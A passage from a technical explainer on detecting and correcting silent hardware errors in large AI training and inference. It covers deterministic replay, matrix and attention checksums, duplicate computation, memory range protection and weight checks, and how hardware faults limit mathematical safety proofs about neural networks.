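Zheng and colleagues built a more precise system, SDCHunter, which replays the full original job deterministically. Ordinary training results vary between runs even on healthy chips, so engineers first have to remove every source of variation other than the hardware.

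The most obvious source of variation between runs is deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the training data. SDCHunter records or regenerates the random choices so that a replay uses the same ones.

The order of arithmetic is harder to control, and it matters because of rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which these finish can vary. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of such sums and turns off features that choose between calculation methods while the program runs. It also fixes how GPUs combine their results over the network.

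These settings stay on during normal training, so the replay runs the same operations as the original job. Zheng and colleagues found that the settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

After an alarm, SDCHunter works in two phases. The first finds the group of GPUs with the fault:

1. The system loads a checkpoint from before the alarm and divides the cluster into two replicas. Each consists of many groups of GPUs, and each group holds a full copy of the model.
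2. Both replicas process the same data, so that every batch passes through two different groups.
3. Within a group, the model's layers form a series of stages on different GPUs. Whenever one stage passes its results to the next, the system computes a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if any bit of the results changes.
4. The system compares the hashes from the two replicas. If they differ and it is unclear which group is wrong, a third replica on spare machines decides by majority.
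5. The system removes the faulty group, and training resumes on the remaining machines from the latest verified checkpoint.

The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the job can resume within an hour. The second phase runs offline. The suspect group and a healthy one repeat the step that went wrong, and the system hashes every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the faulty operation and the GPU that performed it. Engineers then confirm the defect by running hardware tests and, if the GPU passes those, replaying the same work many times.

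SDCHunter uses two phases because detailed checks are slow.

| Where the system computes hashes | Extra running time | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange results | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in part, the operation |
| After every operation | 683.9% | The GPU, the operation and the wrong result |

In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the complete system added less than 4% to the running time. By publication in July 2026, it had handled 40 incidents at ByteDance and cut offline diagnosis from several days to under an hour.

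Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter caught 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs. This figure may overstate its detection rate, because replay was one of the ways to confirm a defect, and a GPU that never failed in a replay might not have been counted. With simulated faults, where the researchers knew the right answer in advance, SDCHunter caught 91%, on average three steps after the fault.

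Google uses a faster form of replay. When it repeated suspicious steps during the training of Gemini 2.5, it also compared checksums from each chip. Within a few minutes, the comparison identified chips that had begun to corrupt data. In earlier large runs, finding these chips could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat every step that might be corrupt.

### Removing and replacing the chip

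Operators often remove more hardware than necessary because idle GPUs are expensive. When a job hangs or slows down, ByteDance may take out a whole group of eight machines even when only one or two are faulty. It tests the others later.

A training job also needs replacements for faulty machines. ByteDance keeps enough spares ready to cover all simultaneous failures an expected 99% of the time, or four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The spares run self-tests before they join the job. For the first Gemini models, Google kept some chips in each group of 4,096 on standby to take over immediately. With Gemini 2.5, training could continue at about 97% of normal speed without the failed part of the cluster until that part recovered.

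Removing a faulty chip doesn't undo the errors it has already made, so engineers also have to choose a checkpoint from before the corruption. The SCOUT system (Wang, 2026) certifies a checkpoint only after replays have found no mismatch. If the newest checkpoint isn't certified, training restarts from an older one.

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the vendors for detailed analysis, and the vendors found nothing wrong with 36% of those. Some of these chips may have been healthy, because Google sometimes returns several chips together when it can't tell which one failed. But vendors often can't run Google's full workloads, so a clean result is weak evidence that a chip is safe to use again.

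### What replay cannot do

SDCHunter starts only after an alarm, and most silent corruption doesn't raise one. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, monitoring the loss and gradient norm would have caught 25% of the defective GPUs. Monitoring the loss caught only 16% of simulated faults, after an average delay of 127 steps. This is the most serious gap for a safety guarantee, because a fault that weakened refusals but left the loss normal would give engineers no reason to start a replay.

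Without waiting for an alarm, SCOUT regularly replays samples of the work alongside the live job and looks for a GPU whose result differs from the majority's. Wang limits the overhead by checking only some layers at a time, so a rare fault can still go unnoticed for a while.

A replay also has to trigger the fault again. If a GPU disturbs the loss in only one step in 10,000, a replay of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of reproducing the disturbance. Comparing hashes improves the odds because it also reveals errors too small to affect the loss. Zheng and colleagues estimate that replay methods that miss these smaller errors could need almost three times as much computation as the whole training run to find such a GPU.

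Engineers who monitor every operation on a faulty chip may see fewer of the errors they are looking for, along with some new ones. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations. NaN values that had not occurred in the original run also appeared.

Repeating the work on the same chip has another weakness, since a defect might produce the same wrong result twice. Mitra and colleagues consider this a minor problem in complex chips because their internal state differs from one run to the next. But some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in every replay, so comparing results from different chips is safer.

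Replay is harder to use once a model is serving users, because the grouping of requests affects the rounding and engineers must reproduce the original grouping to make an exact comparison. They also need a reason to suspect an error in the first place. Meta notes that small errors in inference are harder to detect than large ones and require extensive debugging. It adds that a cluster risks further corruption until engineers find the faulty machine.

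## How a computation can check itself

Replay detects an error by repeating the work, which takes too much computation to do all the time. For some calculations, a program can find part of the answer separately with less work and use it to test the result. Such checks can run during training or use, without waiting for an alarm.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes between 43% and 97% of the running time of language model workloads, according to figures that Altenbernd and colleagues cite. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced a simple way to check it, which they called algorithm-based fault tolerance.

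Take two small matrices, written row by row:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product *AB* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Its rows sum to 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

The shorter route starts by adding up the rows of *B*, which gives 11 and 15. It then multiplies *A* by these two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The two routes have to agree. If **1** is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row, then

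(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

If a fault changes the 50 in the product to 54, the second row adds up to 97, while the shorter calculation still gives 93.

The check needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check reads each of the three matrices once, which takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1% as many. The actual slowdown is larger because chips also spend time moving data. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 12% on Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

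A second checksum can locate the error. Gao and colleagues multiply the first column by 1, the second by 2 and so on before adding up each row. The second row should then give 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the fault it gives 151. The weighted sum is off by 8 and the plain sum by 4. Since 8/4 = 2, the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

This repair assumes that each row has at most one error, but real defects can cause several. On one of ByteDance's defective GPUs, Lei and colleagues found that errors mostly came in groups of four neighbouring numbers, which recurred at regular intervals across the output. If a row has several errors, the calculation may identify a correct number as the faulty one, and "repairing" it would add another error, so it is safer to use the checksum only to detect errors.

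Errors can also cancel. If the fault had also turned 43 into 39, the second row would still have added up to 93, and the plain sum would have missed both errors. The weighted sum would have caught them, because it would have been 39 + 2 × 54 = 147 instead of 143. A check of the columns would have caught them too. None of these checks tests the inputs. If *A* already contains a wrong number, both routes use that number and get the same result.

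### Telling errors from rounding

On a real chip, the two routes usually give slightly different answers even when the hardware is working correctly. Storing a number in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, and a row may contain thousands of such numbers. The program therefore needs a threshold larger than the rounding differences but smaller than the errors it should catch.

The classical threshold is *K* × *u*, where *K* is the number of products the chip adds up for each entry and *u* is the relative rounding error of the format. The theory behind it requires *K* × *u* to be at most 0.01. Khosla (2026) explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* that for *K* = 4,096, *K* × *u* is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format float32 but about 32 in bfloat16. The theory therefore gives no usable threshold for bfloat16, the format in which most models train.

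Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, who trained models on 15 defective nodes, also tested checksums on those nodes in float32. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues think the errors were too small compared with the matrices to stand out from rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect instead that the faults lay outside the matrix multiplication circuits. Switching to float32 may also have avoided some faults, since some of ByteDance's GPUs fail only in particular formats. A more sensitive checksum would help only if Ma and colleagues' explanation is right.

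Khosla used 80 million row differences from a healthy GPU to set a bfloat16 threshold that should give one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished matrix products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), below the 90% target set before the experiment, and none of 600 corruptions in the lowest three fraction bits.

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each row from the largest, smallest and average values in the matrices. In bfloat16, their thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding differences, while an earlier method's thresholds were 160 to 4,200 times the differences across the formats tested. Checks using the new thresholds raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits.

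The larger improvement comes from checking earlier. AI accelerators typically multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in float32, and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. A checksum taken before that last rounding avoids most of the noise. Gao and colleagues estimate that it can detect differences of about one part in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a checksum taken after rounding. However, engineers must modify the GPU program that does the multiplication.

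To compare float32 and bfloat16 checksums, Lei and colleagues added errors about as large as the typical difference between the two routes in float32. Float32 checksums caught 98% of these errors and bfloat16 checksums caught none. The bfloat16 checksums caught all the errors only when the errors were 10,000 times larger.

An error that small may do no harm, but it can reveal a defective chip whose next error is much larger. A simple check can also miss very large errors. In floating-point arithmetic, the comparison "is NaN greater than the threshold?" returns false, so the check can pass an obviously broken result. Khosla found a similar mistake in the study's own analysis code, which had counted non-finite results as undetected and lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. A checksum program therefore needs a separate test for infinite and NaN values.

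### How AEGIS checks a training run

Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, combines checksums with other checks. It is the system that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. AEGIS separates a quick search for suspicious results from the slower work of confirming them:

1. Right after a protected calculation, the GPU computes a checksum or a short fingerprint of the result.
2. If the two routes of a checksum differ by more than the current threshold, AEGIS saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part. For most matrix multiplications, this is one row of the input and the matching row of the output, because the weights stay in memory anyway.
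3. The GPU repeats that part when it would otherwise be idle, for example while it waits for data from another stage of the model. AEGIS also reserves a little time at the end of each step for leftover work.
4. If the repeated result differs by even one bit, AEGIS reports the error, and the job can restart from the previous checkpoint.

The second calculation determines whether an alarm is real, so a false alarm in the first stage causes only a little idle time. AEGIS can therefore use a sensitive threshold. It raises the threshold after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it after a period without alarms.

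Attention has a check of its own, which uses the shares that softmax produces. Call the table of these shares *P*, with one row per position, and the gradient of the loss with respect to attention's output *dO*. The backward pass computes the gradient for the values as

*dV* = *P*ᵀ *dO*.

Each row of *P* adds up to 1, so the calculation only redistributes the numbers in *dO* among the positions. Each column of *dV* must therefore have the same sum as the matching column of *dO*.

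For example, let the rows of *P* be (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and let *dO* be a single column containing 2 and 4. Then *dV* contains 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 and 0 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the entries of *dO* and *dV* both add up to 6. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.5, *dV* becomes 3 and 2, which add up to 5 instead of 6.

This comparison also checks several earlier calculations, because an error in the scores or the softmax usually stops the shares from adding up to 1. It can't detect errors already present in the queries and keys when they reach attention, since softmax turns any scores into shares that add up to 1. This gap matters because errors in queries and keys left the largest lasting differences in Xia and colleagues' forward-pass tests.

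AEGIS's other method can cover this gap. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. On healthy hardware with deterministic settings, the two versions are identical. AEGIS condenses each version into a fingerprint. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether the number of 1s in that position, across all the numbers in that version, is odd or even. Any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint. Two flips in the same position would cancel, so Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that also depends on where each number is.

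Comparing recomputed values found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums, together with warnings about GPUs whose checksum differences far exceeded those of other GPUs doing the same work, found the other six. The comparison found more partly because it covers more kinds of calculation, and partly because AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of the work. Sampling kept the total overhead in production to 0.86%. With every check on, overhead averaged 2.35% in tests with up to 1,024 GPUs.

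To compare the methods, Lei and colleagues trained a model ten times on each of eight machines that had already corrupted data. They used the vendor's diagnostics and four AEGIS checks: checksums for matrix multiplication and for attention, and comparisons of recomputed values within attention and in the wider model. Only one machine, with a matrix multiplication fault, failed all five tests. Five machines failed two tests, and two failed one. Together, the AEGIS checks caught all eight machines, but no single check did.

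One of the two machines that failed a single test had a flaw in the matrix circuits of one execution unit. The ordinary circuits in that unit computed the right answers from the same inputs. Another machine had the memory fault that ECC missed, and AEGIS found it because a value saved in the forward pass had changed by the time the backward pass used it.

The defective GPU that AEGIS missed in production made its error outside the main transformer layers. AEGIS also does not protect some simple operations that work on one number at a time.

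Like replay on a single chip, AEGIS may also miss a defect that gives the same wrong result twice. It adds no communication between GPUs, so each GPU apparently checks its own results. Lei and colleagues report that none of the faults they observed was fully repeatable, but comparing two runs is a poor way to find repeatable faults.

### Computing everything two or three times

Duplicate computation runs every operation twice and compares the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third run lets the system accept the result that two runs agree on.

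If each copy is wrong with probability *p* and the errors are independent, exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³. The chance that a majority is wrong is the sum:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million, so voting makes errors about 330 times rarer. For large calculations, the formula overestimates the error rate, because two faulty copies would usually give different wrong answers and leave no majority. It is exact for a yes-or-no decision, since two wrong copies always agree.

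Voting helps much less if the errors are not independent. Suppose that each of three copies has an error probability of 0.001, and that one in ten of those errors has a cause that affects all three, such as a software bug or a shared defective chip. Voting can't remove these common errors, so the result is still wrong with a probability of about 0.000102, only about ten times better than a single copy. Running the copies on different chips removes some common causes, but a flaw in the chips' shared design or in the software would still affect all of them.

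*SPARe* (2026), which studies how to survive crashes rather than silent errors, found that training time increased in proportion to the number of complete copies of the computation. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues ran every operation twice while slowing training by only 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. Training that recomputes its intermediate results already runs the forward pass twice, so their system compares those two results and fits the remaining duplicate work into idle time. The slowdown on a much larger cluster would depend on how much idle time its GPUs have.

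Xia and colleagues duplicate only the calculations that produce the queries and keys. Elsewhere in the forward pass, they look for a GPU whose intermediate results grow or shrink by an unusual amount within a layer. When ten values were corrupted at a time, this second check caught only 35% of the faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 15% in Qwen3-0.6B. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

Scaling up the loss makes bit flips in the backward pass less harmful. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. Gradients are small, so many of their exponent bits are 0. The program multiplies the loss by 2^15, which makes every gradient 2^15 times larger, and divides the gradients by 2^15 before using them. For example, bfloat16 stores a gradient of 2^−20 with the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left would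 multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent is 122, or 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. The top exponent bit is still 0 for any number smaller than 2, so a flip there remains severe.

### Protecting a model in use

The simplest protection for a deployed model is a range limit. Engineers record the smallest and largest values that each layer normally produces, and the program cuts off anything outside that range. This stops enormous errors but not wrong values within the range.

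*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) applies range limits to memory. GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. RangeGuard uses them to protect a label for each number, which records only the range the number falls in, whereas a conventional code protects the data bits themselves. When the memory circuit stores the numbers, it works out their labels, computes the check bits from the labels and then discards the labels. When it reads the numbers back, it works out the labels again. If the check bits show that a label has changed, the circuit restores the right label and replaces the number with a typical value from that range.

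One version has four ranges, the first of which contains every number between −2 and 2. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, the circuit returns 0.5, the typical value for the first range. It would also return 0.5 for a weight of 0.01 with the same fault, which is bounded but still badly wrong. This version checks only the exponent, so it would miss a change from 0.5 to −0.5.

RangeGuard can handle up to 64 wrong bits in a block. In Ko and colleagues' simulations, Llama-3.2-1B with RangeGuard kept nearly its normal accuracy with up to one flipped bit per million, while the unprotected model began to fail at about one per ten billion. The estimated slowdown was 0.008%. However, the accuracy test used only multiple-choice science questions. RangeGuard's repairs are also approximate, so a repaired model is not exactly the one its developers tested.

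Mubarik and colleagues also leave some errors uncorrected. Their design fully protects the sign and exponent, corrects single errors in the upper fraction bits and leaves the lowest fraction bits unprotected, which makes the error-correcting circuit 27.8% smaller. This saving depends on counting a loss of up to about 1% on most tasks as harmless, and flips in the unprotected bits can still change individual answers.

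Another approach is to check the weights themselves. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a fixed test input, lets it produce one token and compares the numbers in its last layer with a stored reference. Any difference means something has changed. A longer input makes a wrong weight more likely to affect the result. The table shows the ranges across ten models, each with 500,000 single bit flips. The overhead is calculated for a test after every answer of up to 200 tokens.

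| Length of test input | Single bit flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, and Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe because they did not noticeably change the model's average success at predicting text. But a change in rarely used behaviour might not show up in that average, just as it might not show up in the training loss.

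When a test fails, LM-Fix clears the processor's cache and tests again. If the error remains, the program finds the layer with the wrong output, then the rows and columns that contain wrong weights. It recovers the original weights by solving equations with stored reference results, which take 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model. This repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model and can restore up to 50 weights per layer.

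A fixed test input is good at finding lasting changes in the weights. It is much less reliable for calculation errors, which it can detect only if they happen during the test. If a multiplier fails only on certain numbers, the test might never use those numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test also checks only the experts that the router selects for that input. An operator could check all the stored weights by comparing their checksum with that of the original file, but this would not test the circuits that do the calculations.

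### Returning to a correct state

An operator who finds a wrong weight in a deployed model can reload it from a verified copy. Training has no such copy, because the right weights at step 2,000 exist only if every earlier step was right. Engineers therefore have to go back to a checkpoint they believe is clean.

Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, a GPU starts corrupting data at step 1,200, and an alarm sounds at step 2,100. The checkpoints from steps 1,500 and 2,000 both contain corrupted data. Restarting from step 2,000 would repeat only 100 steps but keep the corruption, so engineers have to restart from step 1,000 and repeat 1,100 steps. If the job had deleted that checkpoint to save space, they would have to go back even further.

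A checksum on a checkpoint file detects changes made after the program saved it, but not errors that were already in the weights at that point.

Checking only a sample of calculations makes it hard to tell when a machine's errors began. If a system checks a random 10% of calculations, a defective GPU makes an average of nine unnoticed errors before a check covers one. Restoring the last checkpoint before the alarm removes the detected error but may keep earlier ones. To find the first error, engineers would have to replay older steps on healthy machines.

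Altenbernd and colleagues try to catch the damage within one step, so they don't need a checkpoint. Their program measures the typical size of the weight changes in each part of the model and tracks the largest. If it jumps by much more than usual, the program repeats the step. If the same jump recurs on a healthy GPU, the data or the training settings caused it. Repeating steps undid the damage in their tests, but they switched the simulated fault off during the repeat, and a defective GPU might fail again. Errors too small to cause a jump would also remain in the weights.

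### Comparing coverage and cost

The costs below come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What it checks | Extra running time | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix checksums (V-ABFT) | Matrix multiplications | 12% | Errors hidden by rounding, wrong inputs, all other operations |
| AEGIS | Matrix multiplications, attention and recomputed values | 0.86% with sampling, 2.35% without | Errors that repeat exactly, operations without checks |
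| Full duplication (SpareTrain) | Every operation in training | 3–14% | Errors that repeat exactly |
| Size of weight changes | The result of each training step | About 1% | Errors that change the weights only slightly |
| RangeGuard | Numbers in memory | 0.008% (simulated) | Changes within a range, values already wrong when stored |
| LM-Fix, 200 tokens | Weights of a deployed model | 1.0–7.7% | Some flips in low bits, calculation errors outside the test |

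Xia and colleagues compared several training methods under the same simulated faults. With ten corrupted values at a time, the final loss of an unprotected Llama 3.2-1B was 0.0172 too high. Checking for infinite and NaN values made no difference, and neither did a checksum method that covers only attention, which slowed training by 7.7%. Repeating steps with unusual weight changes reduced the excess loss to 0.0108. Xia and colleagues' own combination of methods brought it almost to zero and slowed training by 1.65%.

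The result shows how important it is to check the right calculations, but the test favoured the winning method, whose designers chose the faults. All the faults were one-off errors, unlike those that AEGIS found at ByteDance, so repeating a calculation always gave the right answer.

The slowdown also depends on the training set-up. Repeating steps with unusual weight changes added about 1% to the running time in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests but 11% to 12% in Xia and colleagues'. A likely reason is that the program examines the weight changes once per step, which adds a fixed delay. That delay is a smaller share of a longer step, and steps took almost 12 seconds for Altenbernd and colleagues' largest model.

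On a job with 10,000 GPUs, an overhead of 0.86% is equivalent to losing 86 GPUs, and an overhead of 14% to losing 1,400. This helps explain why ByteDance samples its checks instead of running every calculation twice. Full duplication is more practical for a small program that makes important decisions than for the training run.

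## What a proof of safety still covers when hardware can fail

Checksums, replay and duplication catch many hardware errors, but none catches all of them. This is a problem for mathematical proofs about AI systems, most of which assume that no such errors occur. A proof can still be useful if its users know which assumptions it depends on and how likely each is to fail.

### What a proof establishes

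A verifier is a program that tries to prove a neural network has a certain property for every input in a given region. The best-studied property is robustness, which means small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a fast way to prove robustness.

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives an image a score of 7 for "3" and 4 for "8", so "3" leads by 3. Suppose this lead can change by at most 5 per unit of distance between two images, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. For any image within a distance of 0.3 from the original, the lead is then at least 3 − 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If the same check succeeds for the other eight digits, the network must read every such image as a "3".

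The proof covers all of these images, while tests could cover only some. But the proof is about a function with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, which no chip computes exactly.

### From exact arithmetic to a chip

Several steps separate the mathematical function from the running system. A proof at a lower level in the table needs fewer assumptions.

| Level of the proof | What it describes | Assumptions that remain |
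|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The network as a formula | Rounding makes no difference, and the software and chip follow the formula |
| Rounded arithmetic | The formula in a given number format, with a given order of operations | The program uses this format and order, and the compiler and chip work correctly |
| Compiled code | The instructions that the processor receives | The chip carries out these instructions and its memory keeps its contents |

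Most neural network verifiers work at the first level. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common file formats for exchanging networks hide details such as number types and numerical optimisations. A verifier that reads only such a file cannot determine what arithmetic the finished system will use. Even a proof about compiled code relies on the chip working correctly.

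### Failed guarantees on healthy hardware

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors alone can make a verifier unsound. Jia and Rinard ran image classifiers with several standard implementations of the same calculation. For each implementation, they found images that the network misclassified even though the verifier had reported a proof that it would not. The images differed between implementations because the rounding errors differed.

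*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network. The two can differ because rounding depends on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit.

To test verifiers, the researchers designed networks whose behaviour depends on such differences. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy on a GPU switched between the same two figures, depending on whether it processed one image at a time or ten. All eight verifiers in the study failed to detect the dependence on number format. They also missed the hardest case of dependence on the order of operations, although that network behaved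 normally in every environment the researchers tried.

These networks show that the verifiers' guarantees can fail, but not how often they fail for ordinary networks. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers with an earlier certifier that was formally verified and used exact arithmetic. False guarantees existed, but only for image changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search found none at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. After deliberate changes to the weights that barely affected accuracy, the same certifier issued at least 24, 204 and 370 false guarantees for the three networks.

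Murray's certifier subtracts an allowance for rounding from the lead before accepting it. It rejected all the known false guarantees. The allowance also prevents it from proving some true guarantees, but measurements from a more precise run of the network can recover some of them.

| Test images | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with rounding allowance | With added measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
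| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Each check takes a few milliseconds, but the method needs fairly precise arithmetic. It certified nothing in float16. Its bounds would also become useless if a network did all its arithmetic in bfloat16 and had a layer with a few hundred inputs or more. Adding up the products in float32, as AI accelerators typically do, would help.

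A fixed order of operations makes practical soundness easier to achieve. Szász and colleagues note that some common verification methods are sound for a deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. ByteDance already fixes the order of operations so that it can replay training on suspect GPUs. Similar settings in a deployed system would make it easier to find faulty chips and to prove properties of the network when it runs on healthy ones.

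### How seL4 states its hardware assumption

Verified software shows how developers can state such assumptions openly. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's processor and memory. Kernels matter for AI safety because sandboxing usually relies on one to keep programs apart. seL4's published proofs show that the kernel's C code matches a formal specification. On some processors, they also cover the compiled binary, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

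seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on ARM processors) and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly. They also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and stays within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply".

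The proofs also assume that the computer has no devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, or that any such devices do not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. GPUs normally access memory this way, so a computer that runs AI models needs verified GPU drivers or some other protection for the proofs to hold.

seL4 presents the list as an advantage, because users have to check a few specific assumptions and can leave thousands of lines of code to the proof. The list also tells an operator where to add hardware protection. ECC, for instance, makes it more likely that the memory keeps its contents, which the proof takes for granted.

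### Proofs that allow for faults

A proof can also account for hardware faults from the start and establish how likely a result is to be correct. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for this purpose. The programmer states the required reliability of each result, and a separate file gives the chance that each hardware operation works correctly.

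Their main example is a part of a video encoder that compares a block of pixels with 20 earlier blocks to find the best match. Each comparison uses 2,564 unreliable operations, so the whole search uses 51,280. If each fails with a chance of 10^-7, the chance that none fails is

(1 − 10^-7)^51,280 ≈ 0.994885.

The programmer required 0.99, so Rely accepts the program. The calculation is conservative because it counts every fault as a failure, even one that leaves the result unchanged.

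Rely itself assumes that the processor fetches instructions correctly and jumps to the right place in the program, and that the checks on memory addresses work. Faults can affect these parts too, as Chai and colleagues showed by simulating errors in memory addresses.

Hardware errors cluster on a few defective chips, so a Rely proof based on the fleet's average failure rate would overstate the reliability of any program running on one of those chips.

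Other methods prove that a network keeps its property whichever bits flip, within a stated limit. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks with weights stored as 4-bit or 8-bit integers. The paper addresses deliberate bit flips, but its proofs apply equally to accidental ones.

Integers make the problem manageable because a bit flip can produce only a few values, all of moderate size. For example, one flip can change a 4-bit weight of −1 only to 7, −5, −3 or −2. The verifier replaces one parameter (a weight or a similar stored constant) with a range that includes all its possible faulty values, then calculates what the network could output. If every possible output still satisfies the property, that parameter is safe. If the ranges are too wide to show this, the verifier uses a slower, exact method.

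Zhang and colleagues tested networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They took 55 combinations of a network and a safety property, each already proved for the fault-free network. They then allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any single parameter, which gave 165 cases. The property held under every allowed fault in only 14 cases. The verifier found a fault that broke the property in 133 cases and ran out of time on the other 18.

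But few parameters could cause such a failure. Depending on the property, the verifier's first stage proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of them safe on average. A fault in a random parameter would therefore usually leave the property intact, although the original proof would no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the parameters that the verifier can't prove safe, instead of all of them, to reduce the overhead.

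A network for reading digits, with about 110,000 parameters, did better. The verifier proved 316 of 360 cases, found a harmful fault in ten and ran out of time in 34. However, a language model with eight billion parameters is more than 70,000 times as large. The proofs also cover only one faulty parameter at a time and assume that the chip calculates correctly, whereas ByteDance's defective GPUs made calculation errors.

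*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why it is hard to allow for faults in many weights at once. A simple network might multiply its input *x* by one weight and then by another. If the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6*x*, which standard methods can handle easily. If the weights are also unknown, the output is a product of three unknowns, which is harder to handle.

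Verifying a network built only from such multiplications and additions takes a reasonable amount of time when its weights are fixed, even if the network is large. Wurm proves that when the weights are uncertain, even if each can vary only within a narrow range, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether any given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. This is a worst-case result, so some networks may be much easier to verify, and it does not rule out proofs about a few flipped bits.

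*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) takes a less demanding approach and calculates the average squared error that random bit flips cause. This average limits how often large errors can occur, though it guarantees nothing about a particular answer. If the average squared error is 0.01, an error of 1 or more can occur in at most 1% of cases. A safety argument could use such a figure if real faults were as random as the calculation assumes.

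### What a proof still buys

Even a proof that ignores hardware faults can support a claim about a system that has them. If all its assumptions hold, the system cannot violate the proved property. Any violation therefore requires either a hardware fault that affects the property and escapes every check, or the failure of some other assumption. This gives a simple bound:

chance of a violation ≤ chance of an uncaught relevant fault + chance that another assumption fails.

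The bound holds even if the two causes are related. For example, suppose a verified controller runs on one GPU for a year. At the incident rate ByteDance measured, 510 FIT, the chance of a silent fault is at most about 0.45%. If checks catch nine in ten faults, and one in ten of the rest could affect the property, the first term is 0.0045%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a sensor reading will fall outside the range the proof covers. The chance of a violation is then at most 1.0045%, so better sensors would improve safety far more than better chips.

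For a calculation that depends on 10,000 GPUs, the first term rises to 45% a year under the same assumptions, and the bound is of little use. A proof that ignores faults is therefore most valuable for a small component that runs on a few well-protected chips.

The proof removes a third term, the chance that the network itself violates the property on some input while everything else works. Tests can reduce this term only slowly. For a controller that makes one decision per second, or about 32 million a year, engineers would need about 9.5 billion random tests without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a violation is below 1%. The test inputs would also have to resemble those in real use. But tests on the real machine cover the chip, compiler and network together, so they can reveal problems that a proof's assumptions rule out.

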